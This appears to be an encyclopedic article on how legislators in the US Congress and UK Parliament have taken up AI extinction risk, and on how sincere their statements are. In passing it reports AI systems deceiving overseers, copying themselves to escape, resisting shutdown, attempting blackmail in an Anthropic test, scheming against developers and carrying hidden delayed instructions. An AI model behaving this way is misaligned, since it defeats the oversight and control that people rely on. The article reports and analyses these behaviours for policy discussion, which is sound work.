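# AI existential risk in national legislatures and the sincerity of what politicians say about it

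## What legislators are being asked to believe, and what sincerity means

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. For years, the idea was discussed mostly by AI researchers and a few philosophers. Since 2023, national legislatures have taken it up, chiefly the United States Congress and the United Kingdom Parliament. Their members have repeated the warning in speeches, signed pledges and introduced bills to restrict or ban some kinds of AI development.

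Listeners cannot tell from the words alone whether a senator who warns of extinction, or a minister who dismisses the warning, believes what they are saying. Private belief may affect the durability of an AI policy agenda, meaning whether its policies and institutions survive after their sponsors lose office or attention moves on. It may also affect the agenda's legitimacy, meaning how acceptable it is given whose views counted, how the decision was made and what it achieved. Some critics suspect securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival to justify exceptional measures.

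### The claim and its neighbours

The claim usually concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, though bills vary in how they define the word. Its proponents argue roughly that companies will use AI to build better AI until the systems outperform the people who supervise them. They say nobody yet has a dependable method for giving such a system the aims its makers intend, and a system with other aims might deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist a shutdown. People would then face a loss of control, meaning they could no longer correct or shut down an AI system that acts against their interests. The worst outcome would be extinction. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who has since joined its board, distinguished loss of control from extinction in a post that appears in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks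 containment*. He expects that without better methods people will permanently lose control of superintelligence, and "if that happens then most people could die".

A politician can accept the first step without accepting the rest. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Self, 2026, *Burnham*). He also read to a committee of MPs from a letter by the AI Security Institute, a government body. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reported that the institute's experts thought AI capabilities might outrun "the ability to oversee and control them", though the experts were highly uncertain. This warning about loss of control leaves open how many people, if any, would die.

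The claim is also about probability. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has put the chance of extinction from AI at 10 to 20 per cent, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts it above 10 per cent within a decade. Axios explained that such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory, but that people outside hear it as they would hear it from an aircraft maker before take-off. A legislator who thinks the chance is 1 per cent and one who thinks it is 50 per cent can both honestly say that AI could end humanity. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, allowed for a low probability in a Senate speech on 2 December 2026. He said that perhaps AI would proceed safely without safeguards, but that he would "be rather safe than sorry", according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national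 emergency'*.

Three other worries are related to the fear of losing control of AI: misuse, job loss and the race with China. In misuse, a person does harm with a system that obeys them, for instance by using it to design a biological weapon. Misuse on a large enough scale could also be existential, but it needs a different remedy, because keeping powerful systems away from criminals does nothing about a system that nobody can control. Job loss is a harm that humanity would survive. The race with China is the fear that a rival state will build the strongest AI first. It gives legislators a reason to speed up domestic companies, which conflicts with the remedies for loss of control. The builder's nationality matters little to those who fear loss of control. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, warns of extinction if anyone develops it "anywhere".

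Politicians sometimes answer a question about one of these with a reply about another. In the week of Burnham's warning, Times Radio asked his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, about an expert who was kept awake at night by the thought of human extinction. "I'm incredibly worried about it," he replied, according to LBC's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*. He then moved to what he called the most chronic risk, that Britain would depend on foreign companies unless it built the technology itself. Only the first five words of his answer support counting him as a believer in extinction risk, because the rest is about industrial policy. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, combines the causes in one sentence of his endorsement for ControlAI, writing that "unsafe development, deployment, or misuse" could be catastrophic or even existential. Sanders also spoke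 about jobs, privacy, children and democracy, but he stated the threat to human existence separately and plainly, as Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) shows.

### The Statement on AI Risk

Campaigners still refer to the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. It states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both Turing Award winners, signed it, as did the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed and that the center's staff had verified signatures by email or personal contact. The Herald,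 a Scottish newspaper, counted more than 350 names at the launch.

Its organisers wanted to make a hard thing easier to say by creating common knowledge, a state in which everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. The same day, the headline of the Los Angeles Times article *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the possibility of a marketing ploy.

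One member of Congress, the California Democrat Ted Lieu, signed. In a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author call him the only sitting legislator in the world to have signed a statement on AI extinction risk by December 2024. Both disclose that they belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded. Their claim is too strong, because the Center for AI Safety's list of signatories identifies Lord Fairfax and Lord Strathcarron as members of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament. The list also includes the astronomer Martin Rees under his Cambridge professorship, and he has sat in the Lords since 2005, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Lord Rees of Ludlow*. The Herald named Browne, also a peer, among the backers at the launch. Lieu may well have been the only elected legislator to sign.

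The sentence he and the peers endorsed gives no probability, date or policy, so a person who thought the risk small could sign it in good faith. A later statement, covered in The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction*, went much further, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. Some of the 2023 signatories have since taken up the subject as legislators. Lieu introduced an AI Kill Switch Act with Representative Moran. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu said it would require the largest developers to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. Rees spoke at the Lords committee stage of an AI Regulation Bill on 4 June 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Lord Rees of Ludlow*.

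### What each act commits a member to

Asking a question in a hearing commits a member to almost nothing. The member may be curious, hostile or reading from an aide's brief. Burnham went on record when he gave his warning to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of the other House of Commons committees. Their questions showed only that they thought the subject worth their time.

Attending a closed briefing requires even less of legislators, because attendance is private. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, a member of ControlAI's staff describes handing parliamentarians the list of 2023 signatories and watching them scan it, sometimes with surprise or discomfort. Members may speak more freely there than anywhere else, but the public learns what they said only from the campaigner.

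Members choose their own words in a floor speech, and those words stay on the record, but the speech doesn't require any further action. The same is true of most contributions to a general debate, such as the one the Welsh MP Ben Lake was to lead in November 2026. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described it as the first of its kind in the Commons.

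Signing a pledge means adopting somebody else's words, so the exact wording matters. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* invites MPs and peers to let their "name and face" appear as supporters. It first reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and chief executives have called extinction risk a global priority. It then states that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and asks the UK government to deliver on its promise of binding regulation. A signatory therefore directly affirms the security threat, but on extinction affirms only that others have called the risk a priority. lgonza and the co-author treat the pledge as recognition of extinction risk and rate it a high-commitment request, well above an early day motion, which members of Parliament support by adding their names. That rating seems generous for members of the governing party, who are asking ministers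 to keep a promise the government has already made.

Signing a letter in support of a named bill goes further. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back a ban on superintelligence proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Labour signatories opposed their own government's policy, while those from opposition parties sided with a Labour backbencher.

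The sponsor of a bill has to defend a legal text. In Britain, a private member's bill is introduced by a member who is not a minister. It seldom becomes law without government support, so the sponsor can gain publicity without having to live with the consequences. The sponsor doesn't need to have written the bill either. ControlAI, for example, invites parliamentarians to "table our bill". An amendment to a government bill is more serious, because the bill will probably pass and ministers have to respond to the amendment. Sobel tabled one in March 2026, with ControlAI's input on the drafting and 11 co-sponsors from three parties. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. lgonza and the co-author noted in May that the Commons had not yet considered it.

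A recorded vote does the most to change the law, but it can be a poor guide to what an individual legislator believes. Parties instruct members how to vote, and a bill often combines many measures. An American legislator who fears superintelligence might vote for a bill containing preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject, to get something else in the bill. Few of these acts amount to a costly signal, an act that requires a much greater sacrifice from someone who does not hold the belief it expresses. Many are closer to cheap talk, which requires no sacrifice and which believers and non-believers can produce equally easily.

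### Sincerity

A speaker is sincere when they believe what they assert, whether or not the belief is true and whether or not they act on it. In 2023 The Herald quoted Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, dismissing the story of superintelligent AI as compelling but "nonetheless false". If she is right, Hinton is sincere but mistaken. A politician who warned of extinction only to win votes would be insincere even if the danger were real.

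A politician can sincerely believe in a danger and still rank it below several others. Lieu said in July 2026 that he was "still freaked out by AI", and in the same appearance said that Congress should balance guardrails against innovation and the race with China (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI*, 2026). A sincere politician can also change his mind. Burnham admitted to the Liaison Committee that he "had to be persuaded" to appoint an AI minister to the Cabinet and was now extremely relieved that he had. His view shifted within four months of taking office, and he could have been honest both before and after. Inconsistency between words and votes gives grounds for suspicion, but a member may also vote against a belief out of party loyalty or because the bill is a bad one.

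Setting public statement against private belief gives four cases.

| | Privately thinks the risk is serious | Privately thinks it is not |
|---|---|---|
| **Publicly says the risk is serious** | Sincere alarm | Feigned alarm |
| **Publicly says it is not** | Concealed alarm | Sincere unconcern |

Feigned alarm is a form of position-taking, which means making a public statement to earn credit with an audience, whatever its effect on policy. Position-taking can also be sincere, since voters may reward a politician for saying what he or she already thinks. Concealed alarm is a form of preference falsification, in which social or political pressure leads someone to state a view in public that differs from their private one. The Center for AI Safety described a similar problem in 2023, when it observed that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks.

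The table does not cover members who have never mentioned extinction. Such a member may be hiding a fear, may think the idea absurd, or may be busy with other work, such as sitting on the agriculture committee. Voting records do not always help. The House of Lords has no procedure for recording an intentional abstention, according to a note on UK Parliament's *Lord Rees of Ludlow* page, so its voting records do not distinguish a peer who stays away on principle from one who is absent for another reason.

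The table also assumes that members have private beliefs, but many may have none, or none that would survive a few follow-up questions. Legislators deal with hundreds of subjects and take most of their opinions from others. "I am not an expert," Sanders wrote in the post that accompanied his speech. "But I do listen to the experts." By his own account, his belief about extinction rests on his trust in people such as Hinton and Bengio. That trust can be sincere even if he has no independent estimate of the danger. Burnham read aloud from a letter whose authors called themselves highly uncertain, so he could take at most an uncertain judgement from it.

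## Expert testimony: how the claim entered the US Congress, 2023 to 2025

Members of Congress hear such experts in public mainly at committee hearings. The chair of a committee or subcommittee picks the subject and invites the witnesses, usually after consulting the ranking member, who leads the other party's members. The choice of witnesses largely decides which risks a hearing covers. Each witness submits a written statement, summarises it aloud and takes questions from the members in turn. The Senate Judiciary Committee also puts its witnesses under oath. At its two best-known AI hearings of 2023, each senator had seven minutes per round of questions.

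The official record of a hearing includes written material as well as testimony. For the hearing of 16 May 2023, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) includes letters and reports submitted by the chair, Richard Blumenthal. One is a memorandum, dated the day before the hearing, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on existential risk. Another, a report by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, takes up more than 1,200 pages. An advocacy group can therefore get its argument into the record without testifying, though no senator has to read it. Senators can also send written questions after the hearing. Four senators, including Thom Tillis, who is not listed as present, sent questions to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

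Members can cite testimony, but they choose how to restate it. Senators with seven minutes for questions tend to ask about the bills they have sponsored and the industries in their states, so in 2023 they often responded to a warning about extinction by asking about something else.

### May 2023: Altman and the question about jobs

Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was its ranking member. They invited Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for criticising current AI. Thirteen senators attended. Blumenthal opened with a recording of his cloned voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Hawley asked whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb.

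In his opening statement, Altman mentioned serious risks and proposed licences for the most capable models, but he did not mention extinction. Blumenthal raised it by quoting Altman, who had once written that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which Blumenthal called his own biggest nightmare, and asked what Altman's was.

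Altman had published the sentence on his blog in 2015, in a post about how such a machine might kill people, so he was not referring to jobs. He did not correct Blumenthal, but replied that the effect on employment was hard to predict, that GPT-4 was "a tool, not a creature", and that the jobs of the future would be better. Montgomery then described IBM's training programmes. Marcus objected, telling Blumenthal that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that "he never told us what his worst fear actually is".

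When Blumenthal invited him to respond, Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He was under oath, but he did not say that AI could kill everyone. Two weeks later he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement about extinction. The exchange is weak evidence about Blumenthal's beliefs, since he may have misread a quotation that an aide had found for him. It is stronger evidence about Altman, who accepted a milder reading of his words from a senator who could regulate his company.

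John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, came closest to describing extinction in plain language. He asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that they might rush to regulate it anyway in a way that could hurt the technology, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use it, deliberately or not, "to kill all of us". He then asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. Asking witnesses to assume the third hypothesis did not commit Kennedy to believing it, and he had paired it with a warning against regulation. In response, Altman gave the hearing's most concrete answer about loss of control. He proposed an agency to license models above a certain level of capability, outside audits, and safety tests, such as checking whether a model could copy itself and escape "into the wild".

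Other senators asked about their own subjects. Amy Klobuchar, who chaired the Rules Committee and was working on election bills, had asked ChatGPT about a polling place in Minnesota and received a false address. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, for whom ChatGPT had written a song in the style of Garth Brooks, asked how OpenAI would pay musicians. Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power to argue that a company should need a licence to build such a tool and that an agency should be able to take the licence away. Altman agreed, but Montgomery did not think a new agency was necessary.

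Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, called the day historic because he could not recall large companies pleading with senators to regulate them. Altman's plea committed him to almost nothing, since no bill was near passage. In May 2025 he returned to the Senate to appear before the Commerce Committee with executives from Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, they urged lawmakers to take a hands-off approach. Altman may have changed his mind, or he may have seen that a Republican Senate would welcome a different message. Either way, the reversal is a reason to be cautious about treating a company's request for regulation as proof of its fears.

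### July 2023: three witnesses who said it plainly

For the hearing on 25 July 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley invited Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. This panel was far more worried about losing control of AI than the one in May. Only five senators came, but Blumenthal noted that many colleagues were flying back that day, so the low attendance does not necessarily mean a lack of interest.

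Russell told the senators that Alan Turing had warned in 1951 that machines would take control once they exceeded human powers. He compared the world's response to sending an out-of-office reply to an alien civilisation that had emailed to announce its arrival. His own research question was, "How do we maintain power forever over entities more powerful than ourselves?" He called for a mandatory kill switch, triggered if a system broke into other computers or copied itself, and for the forced recall of systems that broke the rules. Bengio thought human-level AI could arrive within a few years or decades. By his calculations, good regulation might cut the probability of a rogue AI by a factor of 100 but could not bring it to zero, so he also wanted governments to fund research into defences. Witnesses had begun to draw on earlier testimony. Bengio recalled Altman telling the May hearing that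 AI could go "terribly wrong", which was stronger than Altman's actual words, "quite wrong".

Amodei focused more narrowly. He divided the risks into short-term ones such as bias, medium-term ones such as misuse, and the long-term one that autonomous models might threaten humanity, then spent his time on the medium term. He said Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for six months and found that AI tools could already fill in some of the missing steps in making a biological weapon, though incompletely and unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that they could fill in all of them within two to three years. Even before questioning began, he had partly framed the danger from AI as a problem senators could address with familiar tools such as export controls, testing and national security law.

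Blumenthal's language had changed since May, and he no longer confused extinction with job loss. In the second transcript, also published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he said the witnesses had given fact-based views of dangers that might include "even human extinction". Minutes later he added that "the dangers are not just extinction but loss of jobs", and again called job loss one of the worst nightmares. But his first question was about threats to the 2024 election, because nothing focused Congress's attention like an election. All three witnesses answered about disinformation.

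Hawley described a dystopia in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI and were "basically governments unto themselves", and called this "the true nightmare". He pressed Amodei on Google's stake in Anthropic, asked how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect the supply of chips, and read out the average hourly pay, between $1.46 and $3.74, of Kenyan workers who had screened violent material for ChatGPT. Klobuchar asked about fraudsters who imitate a granddaughter's voice. Blackburn said that the country singer Martina McBride had refreshed a Spotify playlist 13 times before a song by a woman came up. These are real problems, and the senators had worked on some of them for years, but solving them all would not resolve the question of control that Russell had raised.

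In the second round Blumenthal returned to superhuman AI. He described a system that might, on its own, develop a pandemic virus, decide that Joe Biden should not be the next president, or poison Washington's water. Any constituent could grasp these examples, and they preserved the point that the machine would act without a human telling it to. He asked about "safety brakes" to shut systems down, and all three witnesses wanted a duty to report dangerous failures. But he did not expect a pause in AI development, because companies were in a gold rush. Of the senators present, he gives the best grounds for inferring real concern, because he raised the subject several times and asked follow-up questions when he could have moved on to a more popular one.

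*Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was meant to include only a few quotations, but its writer found that the hearing dealt with existential risk a surprising amount. That is a fair description of what the witnesses and Blumenthal said, but the excerpts leave out the discussion of playlists and phone scams. Campaigners used the hearing at once. In *US Senate Hearing ‘Oversight of AI*, a Future of Life Institute statement issued the same day, Aguirre (2023) praised the committee for consulting experts, warned of "catastrophic and even existential risks" and asked Congress to regulate immediately.

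The first bill to come out of the hearings would have denied AI companies the protection of Section 230, the law that shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post. Both senators regarded that law as Congress's great mistake on social media, and they introduced the bill in the weeks before the July hearing. Later in 2023 they proposed that companies building advanced models register with a federal agency, which could audit the models and issue licences. This proposal was closer to what the witnesses had asked for, but Congress did not expedite it.

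### Behind closed doors: the AI Insight Forums

Between September and December 2023, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, held nine AI Insight Forums, closed to the press and public, in which senators listened to executives, researchers, trade unionists and civil society groups. The first took place a day after two Senate subcommittees had held AI hearings, as Miller reported in *Transcript* (2023). The eighth, on 6 December, was titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Its guests included Bengio and Russell, as well as people who doubted the danger, such as the AI researcher Andrew Ng. The title suggests that the subject had become more prominent since Blumenthal's question about jobs seven months earlier.

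Hawley stayed away from the first forum and objected to Congress taking advice from the biggest technology companies with the public shut out. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, likewise complained that billionaires were lobbying senators in private. Closed meetings do have an advantage, since a senator can admit ignorance or fear without worrying about press coverage. But at an open hearing, anyone can watch a senator treat a warning about extinction as one about unemployment, and watch Marcus object. The forums left written statements from guests but little public evidence of how senators had reacted.

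Schumer and three colleagues published a bipartisan road map for AI legislation in May 2024. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say* reported that the road map and its associated material mentioned existential risk just once. The passage noted that some participants in one briefing were "quite concerned" that AI systems might cause severe harm, while others were more optimistic. The road map replaced the earlier term "doomsday" with "severe harm" and sent AI legislation to the ordinary committees.

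One guest's view reached the public through Chris Padilla, an IBM vice-president, who told reporters that Montgomery had said at a Schumer briefing that she did not think AI was an existential risk to humanity and that the country did not need a licensing regime. The account comes from Montgomery's employer, which spent $5.6 million on lobbying in 2023 on issues that included AI. On regulation, at least, she appears to have taken much the same position at the briefing as she did under oath in May 2023, when she told Graham that no new agency was needed.

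### The 2024 framework on extreme risks

In April 2024 four senators proposed federal oversight of frontier models, meaning the largest and most advanced AI models. They were Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, both Republicans, Jack Reed, a Democrat, and Angus King, an independent. Under their proposal, a federal agency or coordinating body would enforce safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats and review those safeguards as the technology changed.

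Romney told Roll Call that nobody in the United States had yet restricted actions "that could lead to existential, or health, or other serious consequences". But governments already had departments to deal with all four threats in the senators' framework, and its stated aims left out a system that escapes human control. The senators may have chosen their list because a terrorist with a biological weapon is easier to legislate against than a system that resists its operators.

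Lieu, who had signed the 2023 statement, was pursuing a similarly narrow measure. He and Representative Sara Jacobs had a provision in the annual defence bill that would keep a human involved in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. On AI that might explain how to build a better chemical or biological weapon, he said that he and his colleagues were "still gathering data". His case suggests that a bill's scope can be a poor measure of its sponsor's beliefs, since he started with the part he thought he could pass.

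Romney expected little progress in 2024 because Congress moved "as slow as molasses", he said, "particularly in an election year". In December the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, turned the framework into a bill that would have set up an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department. Its title, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, would suit a bill about competition with China. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended about two weeks later, and Romney, who had not run again, left the Senate.

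### June 2025: two races before the House China committee

The most striking exchanges about existential risk in this period came on 25 June 2025, when the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party met to discuss why American AI had to lead. The witnesses were Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy; and Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who ran government affairs for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group.

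Beall told the committee that the United States was in two races, one with China for commercial, military and diplomatic advantage, and another towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time". He argued that everyone could face an existential crisis if any country developed superintelligence under present conditions. He recommended that the United States protect its technology from theft, promote it abroad and in its own armed forces, and prepare for superintelligence, possibly through a narrow agreement with China if each side could verify what the other was doing.

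Beall's testimony was clever for that audience because he endorsed deregulation and faster deployment in the first race and did not ask members to give up their rivalry with China. But members could agree with him about the first race and ignore the second. His examples of disaster also mixed the two causes. He described incurable viruses and ruined power grids as the result of superintelligence "in the wrong hands or without guardrails", so a member could leave thinking the solution was to keep superintelligence in American hands.

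Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, went furthest in accepting Beall's argument. She told him his testimony made clear that superintelligence was "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their systems, and then whether a loss of control by any state, "including our own", could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to contain. The second question dropped the assumption that the danger depends on which country builds the AI. But she attributed the claim of an existential threat to Beall, and she had first asked about cuts to public institutions and the duties of industry. Her time ran out before he could answer.

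Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members" and that anyone who felt no urgency was not paying attention. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* featured both quotations prominently. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which Russell had defined for the senators as machines that match or exceed human capabilities in every relevant dimension.) *Congress Asks Better Questions*, by the blogger thezvi, gives the context, covering the hearing member by member from the video. Johnson also warned that losing the race could set off a global crisis, and asked about the dangers of building data centres abroad and whether safety would slow America down. Clark replied that safety sold products, as airbags and seat belts had sold cars. Mahnken, asked the same question, thought too much emphasis on safety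 could slow the country down. Johnson's fear may well have been genuine, but much of it seems to have been about losing the race.

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, showed a firmer grasp of the technology. He explained that a modern AI system "effectively writes the rules" it follows, whereas programmers once wrote each rule, and that such systems would soon be able to do their own research and development. That is an early step in the argument that humans could lose control of AI. Moran was concerned about strategic surprise, in which a rival makes such a leap first. He also asked Clark what mattered most for winning, and Clark named electric power, then computing capacity.

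Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, showed a film clip of what he called a rogue AI army and announced an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to humans. thezvi agreed with the aim but pointed out that nobody knows how to ensure either. Krishnamoorthi also discussed the Chinese company DeepSeek and smuggled chips, and wanted to keep Chinese AI models out of the federal government.

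Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, had read about Anthropic's experiments. In one test scenario, its model Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer. Other work had shown that a model could behave normally for months before a hidden instruction took effect. Dunn asked Clark whether an AI might use his bank details against him. Clark said no, and said the company tests its models and publishes the results. "I'm not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn replied. He then asked Mahnken which mistakes Congress might make in a world with AGI. Mahnken said export controls might be too weak and regulation too heavy.

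Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed something like the Geneva Conventions to limit what adversaries might do with AI "at the extremes". Beall began his answer with missiles and autonomous weapons and had only just reached the subject of superintelligence when time ran out. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, predicted that the first country to build superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century. This reverses Beall's point, because Torres assumed that a country could win the second race and thought it should be the United States.

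Peter Wildeford, an AI forecaster quoted by thezvi, called the 2025 hearing the most "AGI-serious" congressional discussion in history. Transformer wrote that the members' awareness would have been unthinkable months before, but conceded that Washington had gone through a similar moment in spring 2023 and that its own optimism might be wishful thinking. The July 2023 hearing also has a strong claim to Wildeford's description, because its witnesses discussed the control problem in more depth. However, Blumenthal pursued the subject almost alone at that hearing, whereas at least half a dozen members from both parties raised some form of it in 2025. They did so in a committee focused on China, while the Senate was considering a ban on state AI regulation.

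### Did Jack Clark hold back?

thezvi's harshest criticism was of a witness who shared many of his concerns. Clark told the committee that winning the race was "a necessary but not sufficient achievement" and that "we have to get safety right". He thought powerful AI, comparable to a country of geniuses in a data centre, could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027. He mentioned the blackmail results and called for stronger federal testing. thezvi credited him with all this, but complained that he kept pulling back from the brink. When Dunn was worried, Clark reassured him. When Shontel Brown of Ohio asked about workers, Clark talked about adjustment, although Amodei had predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. In thezvi's view, Anthropic knew that the situation was worse than Congress realised and hid this as a matter of strategy.

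If that is right, Clark is a case of concealed alarm. The hearing shows what he left out, but not why. Amodei had already told the Senate under oath that autonomous models might threaten humanity, so the company was hardly keeping the idea secret. Clark may also have believed what he told Dunn, since a model that attempts blackmail in a test cannot necessarily empty a congressman's bank account.

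Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, gave Clark reason to be cautious. She noted that senior people at Anthropic had worked for the Biden administration and for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, and asked how the company managed potential conflicts of interest. Clark answered that Anthropic had a simple goal, to win the race and make technology people could rely on. thezvi called the answer deeply disappointing but acknowledged that Clark was in a bind. A witness who talks about extinction before a committee that suspects his motives risks losing the members he most needs to persuade, but if he avoids the subject, he gives them no reason to think it urgent. Other witnesses could speak more freely, and near the end of the hearing Beall warned that AI could make people "not just unemployed, but unemployable".

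### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

On 29 September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which put loss of control into legal language. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. The programme would cover any system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that only the largest developers would reach. Developers of these systems would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained system behaves. Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying, and the penalty for violations would be at least $1 million a day.

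The department would test how likely a system is to escape human control, deceive its overseers or fall into an adversary's hands, among other dangers. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, it would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, drawing on the test results. The bill also requires the department to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

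Much of the bill goes back to the witnesses of 2023. Amodei had asked for compulsory testing, and Altman had suggested tests for systems that copy themselves and escape. The bill is milder than the licensing scheme the two senators had proposed earlier, because it requires developers to submit to evaluation but does not require their systems to pass. Sponsoring a bill that explicitly named the problem of machines acting for themselves was still a considerable move for Hawley. In July 2023 he had listed his legislative priorities as workers, children, consumers and national security, and had barely mentioned that problem. He continued to campaign on jobs and children as well.

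The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, had used the May 2025 hearing with Altman to attack European-style AI rules, so he was one of the senators least likely to advance the bill. The Senate had not voted on it by the end of summer 2026, and its supporters were pressing for a vote that autumn.

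## Private briefings and public pledges: the United Kingdom and Canada

Committee chairs brought extinction risk into Congress by inviting witnesses to discuss it in public. In Britain the work began with private meetings requested by ControlAI, a campaign group that had no contacts in Parliament when it started in late 2024. By May 2026 it counted 125 parliamentarians who had signed its statement, and some of its supporters had led debates or tabled an amendment. In September one of them introduced a bill.

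Nearly everything known about the meetings comes from ControlAI or people who work with it. Parliamentarians' later remarks in debates are in Hansard, the official record, which anyone can check.

### From a cold email to a signature

The campaign has five stages: cold contact, a private briefing, a request to sign the statement, a public remark and action in Parliament. In an account ControlAI published in May 2025, its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez says she first looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, but this was slow, so she began writing to the rest as well. She followed up with those who did not answer, and some thanked her for it. MPs typically have three to five staff, who mostly handle constituents' problems, and some peers have none. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, and she estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians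 she met were only somewhat familiar with AI.

A briefing takes about 45 minutes. García Martínez opens with the 2023 statement and its signatories rather than the bare claim that AI could cause extinction, because the listener would ask how and she lacks the authority to answer convincingly. She then explains that developers don't understand much of how the AI systems they train work. She describes experiments in which models schemed against their developers, and points out that the makers of bridges, drugs and aircraft have to demonstrate safety first. She also brings press cuttings and a YouGov poll, run with ControlAI, in which 87 per cent of respondents wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release.

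Some parliamentarians suspect that technology executives are exaggerating the danger to attract investors. She replies that Hinton left Google to speak about the risks and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to do the same. Another parliamentarian trusted company boards to stop anything unacceptable, because "that is what boards are for!"

Parliamentarians are usually too polite to tell a visitor that the meeting was a waste of time, so García Martínez disregards compliments and watches whether they sign, introduce a colleague or offer to sponsor an event. These actions are a better test than praise, though signing takes little effort. Several signatories went further and gave public statements when The Guardian reported that the campaign had passed 100 supporters. One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?"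 García Martínez now brings up possible next steps earlier, and ControlAI advises on debates, amendments and legislation.

She had expected Labour and Conservative members to react differently, but found that party mattered less than personal history, such as a background in computer science, an interest in environmental problems or a child who works in technology.

### Three reasons to sign

The UK statement says that experts are concerned about extinction and that superintelligence, unlike specialised AI, threatens security. It also calls for the binding regulation that Labour promised in 2024. A member could sign because of any one of these points, and the signature wouldn't show which. Parliamentary staff had warned ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but the statement attributes the word to experts.

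Supporters give varied reasons in their speeches. ControlAI's listed backers include Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister, and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who has co-chaired a parliamentary group on AI for nine years. Neither used the word "extinction" when they spoke in a debate on 8 January 2026. Camrose wanted an agreed definition of artificial general intelligence and more international coordination. Clement-Jones discussed the problem of controlling machines more powerful than people, then pressed the minister on legislation, skills and energy use.

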